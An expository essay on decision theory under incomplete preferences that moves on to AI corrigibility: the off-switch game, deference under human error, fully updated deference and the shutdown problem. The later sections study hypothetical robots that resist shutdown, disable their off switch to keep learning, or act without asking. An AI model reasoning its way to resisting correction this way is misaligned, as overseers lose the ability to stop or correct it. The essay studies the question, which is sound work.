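Philosophers often object to this sort of resolve because it can require people to carry out a plan when they would now prefer to do something else. The woman can keep to her plan without acting against her preferences, because when someone offers her the original law job, she doesn't prefer it to music.

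Planning works only if she knows what offers to expect. If the second swap comes as a surprise, she can take her earlier choices into account instead. Bales and colleagues mention Michael Mandler's work on agents who do this. For example, she could refuse any option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She gave up the law job with the extra $100, so she would refuse the original law job, but she could still accept the law job with an extra $200. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a more formal rule for agents with preference gaps and proves that it protects them from such losses.

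Gustafsson's assumption rules out this solution. Suppose a second woman also has the music job but has never had a chance at the better-paid law job. If someone offers both women the original law job, their options are identical, so on this assumption the first woman may accept if the second may. But the first woman has a reason to refuse that the second lacks, since accepting would complete a series of choices that leaves her worse off by her own standards. She can refuse without giving up anything she prefers to the music job. So I don't think the two swaps show that her preferences are irrational, though they do show that she can't safely treat each choice as if it were her first.

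A simpler policy is to swap only if the new option is better than or exactly as good as the old one. According to Peterson, Espinoza suggests stopping the pump with this kind of "status quo bias". It prevents the loss from the two swaps, but it can make the agent miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose Mira can trade two marbles for four matchsticks today, and two matchsticks for four marbles tomorrow. She has no preference about either trade, so she refuses both. Accepting both would have left her with two more marbles and two more matchsticks.

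*Why Not Subagents* gives the example of an agent that will never trade mushroom pizza for anchovy, or anchovy for mushroom. One of the post's authors used to think that such an agent need not be following a dominated strategy, one worse than another it could have followed, but he now thinks that incomplete preferences do imply one. Mira's refusals show how this can happen, but she can avoid it if she knows both trades are coming, because she can compare her plans and accept both. If she doesn't know, remembering her earlier choice won't help, since she can't go back and accept the first trade after hearing about the second.

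Pettigrew gives a similar example for imprecise credences. A bookmaker offers an agent a bet that pays £3 if a tennis player wins her match, and then a bet that pays £3 if she loses. Each bet costs £1, so taking both guarantees a gain of £1. But for some sets of credences, maximality and E-admissibility each let the agent decline both bets.

### Tossing a coin when the functions disagree

Pettigrew has another objection, which doesn't depend on sure losses. Someone who follows maximality or E-admissibility sometimes wouldn't be happy to let another follower of the same theory choose for her. His example concerns sets of credences, but the same reasoning applies to sets of utility functions.

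Suppose a ski trip is worth between £400 and £800 to the woman, depending on which function in her set we use. She doesn't know the price yet, and she thinks any price from £0 to £1,000 is equally likely. If the price is between £400 and £800, the functions disagree and she may buy the trip or not. She could toss a coin in those cases, or buy the trip whenever it costs less than £600.

| Value of the trip | Average loss from tossing a coin | Average loss from the £600 limit |
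|---|---|---|
| £400 | £40 | £20 |
| £600 | £20 | £0 |
| £800 | £40 | £20 |

We measure losses against buying the trip exactly when it costs less than it is worth. On every utility function in her set, the £600 limit is on average £20 better than tossing a coin. She should therefore object if someone else tosses a coin for her, even though each resulting choice is permissible on its own.

She can follow the £600 limit without giving up maximality, since following it never leads her to a choice that maximality forbids. She also doesn't have to believe that the trip is worth £600 to her. Any limit from about £520 to £680 is also better than tossing a coin, according to every one of her utility functions. But if she picks a limit and keeps to it, her purchases will look like those of someone who knows exactly what a ski trip is worth to her.

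## What happens when a machine is built to be uncertain of its objective?

Some computer scientists want to deliberately make machines uncertain of their own utility functions. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it usually can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine whose objective is to maximise a particular person's utility, although it doesn't know her utility function. The machine's candidate utility functions are the ones that might be hers.

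### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an act that would be worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act without giving her a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling her its plan and letting her either allow the act or switch the robot off.

Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6·10 + 0.4·(−10) = 2. If the person never makes mistakes, she will allow the act when U is 10 and switch the robot off when U is −10, so deferring is worth 0.6·10 + 0.4·0 = 6.

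Deferring to such a person always gives the robot the larger of U and 0. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of U or less than 0:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The robot therefore never loses by deferring, and it gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of information.

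If the robot replaced its candidates with their mean, it would treat the act as worth 2 for certain. It would then have no reason to defer, because the mean leaves out the connection between what the person wants and what she will do, as in the cake-shop example. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 1.

Deferring to someone who makes no mistakes doesn't require a common scale. If a unit on the second candidate counts for k times as much as a unit on the first, acting is worth 6 − 4k, but deferring is worth 6 whatever k is. The self-confident rule doesn't require a common scale either, but the robot can't follow that rule by itself because it doesn't know which utility function is right. It can get the same result by leaving the choice to someone who does know.

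### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the robot assigns probability p to U = 10, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e whatever U is. Acting is then worth 10·(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10·(p − e). If p is more than a half, the robot should defer only if e is less than 1 − p, which means the person is less likely to make a mistake than the robot would be if it acted.

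| Probability that U is 10 | Act | Defer, no mistakes | Defer, 10% mistakes | Defer, 30% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring to a person, and it does worse by deferring if the person might make a mistake. Sometimes we want a robot that doesn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

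They also study a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C),

where π(U) is the chance that she allows an act worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it just as often but at random. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when her decisions depend more strongly on U.

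A robot that is less certain of its objective than its evidence warrants will be less useful, so designers should not make robots as uncertain as possible. The loss is greater when the robot has more acts to choose from. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

When the robot is already confident, even rare misunderstandings can cancel the gain from deferring. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) adapts an example from a book by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the game. Rob, a robot, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9·45 = 40.5. Neth points out that if Rob mishears yes as no, or no as yes, 2 per cent of the time, asking is worth only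 about 39.7, so Rob should book without asking.

This is consistent with Good's theorem about free information, because the theorem concerns agents that can ignore unreliable information, whereas a robot that defers has to accept the person's decision. Suppose the robot in the table is 95 per cent confident that U is 10, and the person makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time. If she says no, its confidence should drop only to about 68 per cent. If it were free to decide after hearing her answer, it would go ahead anyway.

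The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a robot has code for deleting files on someone's computer. Only she knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

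| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always defers, the human's best policy is to allow the code only when she has version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. Although she never makes a mistake given what she knows, they do better if the robot runs the code for 1.0 without asking and defers only when it has the code for 2.0, which is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the robot could tell her which code it had, always deferring would be worth 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving her more information, or letting the two communicate a little, can make the robot defer less.

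### After the machine has learned

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their game, which is that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision to allow the act or press the switch. If the robot had another way to learn about U, it might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to the whole approach. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), it was a response by Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to Russell's research group at Berkeley. A robot starts with three equally probable candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and begins to favour U₁. It then sees people approaching its off switch and concludes that the right function must be U₂ or U₃. Suppose, for illustration, that its best compromise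 between these two scores 6 on each. If it shuts down, people will achieve 8 on whichever function is correct, so it should let them switch it off. But if it could avoid being switched off, watch people until it knew which function was correct, and then achieve 10 on that one, it would do better to resist.

We might reply that, if the robot is right about all this, people are also better off when it resists, since 10 is more than 8 by their own standard. But the robot's list of candidates may leave out their real utility function, or it may misinterpret their behaviour. According to Arbital, we could do without an off switch if we knew how to choose candidates and probabilities that would reliably lead the robot to the right function, but probably no one does. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a similar result by Ryan Carey, that a robot with mistaken assumptions about people's values or rationality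 may still resist correction.

Designers could also try to leave the robot with doubts that no evidence can resolve. But once it has nothing left to learn, it will maximise the mean of the remaining candidate utility functions. Its doubts will then have no effect on how it chooses, just as the fruit buyer's had none when she had only one lunch to choose.

Even a robot with the right utility function on its list can be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build a shape out of blocks. The first possible shape needs its next block at the side. The second needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person chooses moves as if she were building alone. If she wants the first shape, she will certainly put the next block at the side, and if she wants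 the second, she will do so half the time. When the robot sees a block at the side, a probability of b for the first shape therefore becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

If b was below 1/3, the result is still below 1/2, so the robot builds the second shape whatever she does.

The robot can solve this by assuming that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she wanted the second shape, she would do better to put the block on top, because that would leave no doubt, so a block at the side must mean that she wants the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a limited class of such tasks, interpreting people's actions this way lets them convey any goal in a single move.

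### Learning from a record of choices

The off-switch game takes the robot's beliefs about U as given. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon model how the robot could get them. They had already proved some of that paper's results in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).

First, the person sends the robot a record of her choices between pairs of acts. The robot starts with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over utility functions. Under this distribution, the utilities of any group of acts follow a joint normal distribution, and similar acts typically have similar utilities. The robot then updates by Bayes' rule. If the person never makes mistakes, her choice of y over z rules out every function that ranks z higher. Otherwise, she chooses y with probability

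Φ((u(y) − u(z)) / (√2·σ)),

where σ measures how noisy her choices are, and Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. This is a random-utility model like the ones we have already seen.

The robot then considers replacing the status quo with a new act. Let m be the average advantage it expects from the new act, and q the standard deviation of that advantage. If we write s = √(q² + 2σ²) and use φ for the standard normal density, the paper's formula for the gain from deferring, compared with keeping the status quo, simplifies to

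m·Φ(m/s) + (q²/s)·φ(m/s).

Acting without asking gains m. Suppose that m and σ are both 1. If q is 2, deferring gains about 1.26, so the robot should defer. If q is 0.5, deferring gains only about 0.80, so it should act. The general results are:

| | Robot certain of her utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never makes mistakes | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
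| She sometimes makes mistakes | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the numbers |

A robot that knows people make mistakes will defer to them only if it is uncertain of its objective, and even then it may not. If asking reduces utility, a robot that is certain will never ask. Benavoli and colleagues get similar results when the person can't distinguish acts whose utilities differ by less than a threshold.

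In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot with a single best estimate of a person's utilities never deferred, while robots using three different approximations to Bayes' rule made similar decisions to one another and sometimes deferred. The researchers concluded that designers shouldn't use models that give only a single estimate. The results also partly answer Neth's objection that exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that finding a joint strategy for a person and a robot that guarantees more than about 63 per cent of the best possible value is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case.

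Benavoli and colleagues assume that the robot knows how noisy the person's choices are, and that she reports them honestly. They argue that she has no reason to lie to a robot that shares her objective. They acknowledge that their guarantees can fail when she and the robot have different beliefs about the world, as in the file-deletion example.

### Why let people say that they can't choose?

Benavoli and colleagues next consider a person with preference gaps, whom they represent with two utility functions. If she has to choose between options that the functions rank differently, they suppose she averages the functions with a weight that varies from choice to choice.

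For the woman with the two job offers, law has the higher weighted average utility whenever the weight on u₁ is above 5/9. If the weight is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, she chooses law about 29 per cent of the time. But she always chooses a better-paid law job over the same job with less pay, because both utility functions rank it higher. The models of He and Natenzon predict the same pattern.

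A robot that assumes she has only one utility function will see her choices between law and music as mistakes. If it is also certain of that function, it will never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore object to the usual way of training language models on human preferences, in which people must say which of two answers is better. They want people to be able to say that they can't compare the answers, so that the robot can learn more than one utility function. The robot still uses precise probabilities, but it assigns them to pairs of functions and doesn't weight the two functions within a pair. Benavoli and colleagues make this point in reply to critics who think machines should use imprecise probabilities.

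Benavoli and colleagues claim that if the person never makes mistakes, deferring is then never dominated, that is, no alternative has a higher expected utility on both functions. This would be a weaker guarantee than before. Suppose the woman has the music job, and a robot that knows both her utility functions could move her to the law job. If it asks, she will keep the music job. But neither job dominates the other, so the robot may also move her without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot takes no action when it can't compare its options, but this is an extra rule.

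The claim is also false in some cases where the robot is uncertain. Suppose it thinks a new act is equally likely to be better than the status quo by 10 on the first function and worse by 1 on the second, or the other way round. In both cases the human has a preference gap and will keep the status quo, so deferring gains nothing. Acting gains 4.5 on average on each function, so it dominates deferring. The paper's proof treats each function separately, as if she could choose the better option on each, but she has to make one choice for both. The same problem can arise with the normal distributions the paper uses. If the act's advantages on the two functions are independent and normal, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1, acting gains an average of 1 on each function and deferring only about 0.91.

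This has the same structure as Mira's coin toss between trades of marbles and matchsticks. Anyone who accepts Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance can deny that the robot in the first example should prefer to act, since the person prefers neither possible result to the status quo. But the robot would then need a different decision rule from the paper's.

### Putting obedience first

The last part of the paper doesn't rely on uncertainty to make the robot obey. *The shutdown problem* (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It proves that agents meeting some apparently harmless conditions will often try to interfere with the button.

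Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar result in their own model. If preferences about being on or off are independent of preferences about tasks, the robot's utility function is a number for being on or off plus a number for its tasks. To obey every order to shut down, the robot must value being off so much more than being on that no task could make up the difference. To obey every order to stay on, it must value being on more than being off by a similarly large margin. Fixed numbers can't meet both conditions, so the value of being off has to depend on the order.

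A robot given a finite bonus for obeying will still disobey if its tasks are worth more than the bonus. If the bonus is 25 and each task is worth 10, the robot will give up two tasks to obey a shutdown order, but not three. An infinite bonus would also fail, because infinity plus 3 is the same as infinity plus 5, so the robot could no longer compare tasks. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic ordering, in which the robot compares its options first by whether they obey the shutdown order, and by their value for its tasks only if they tie. They call such preferences non-Archimedean because no number of tasks can add up to the value of obeying. However, if the total value of the robot's tasks had an upper limit, a large enough finite bonus would work.

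These preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. Suppose the robot can obey and do a task worth 5, obey and do a task worth 3, or disobey. No gamble between the first and the last is exactly as good as the second, because even the smallest chance of disobeying makes the gamble worse than the second option.

A robot that puts obedience first doesn't obey in order to learn, so it has no reason to resist once it has learned everything it can. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also uses a lexicographic order, and proves that this order makes an assistant wait for a decision and preserve its off switch even in cases like those of Garber and colleagues.

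Absolute priorities are harder to apply when the robot can't be sure what its acts will do. Benavoli and colleagues note that driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave absolute priority to not killing might refuse to drive. They think an order to shut down is easier to handle because it is clear what obeying involves. But in their model, the robot chooses directly whether to shut down. If a real robot thought one task had a one-in-a-billion chance of damaging its off switch and another had none, it would have to choose the second, however much more useful the first might be.
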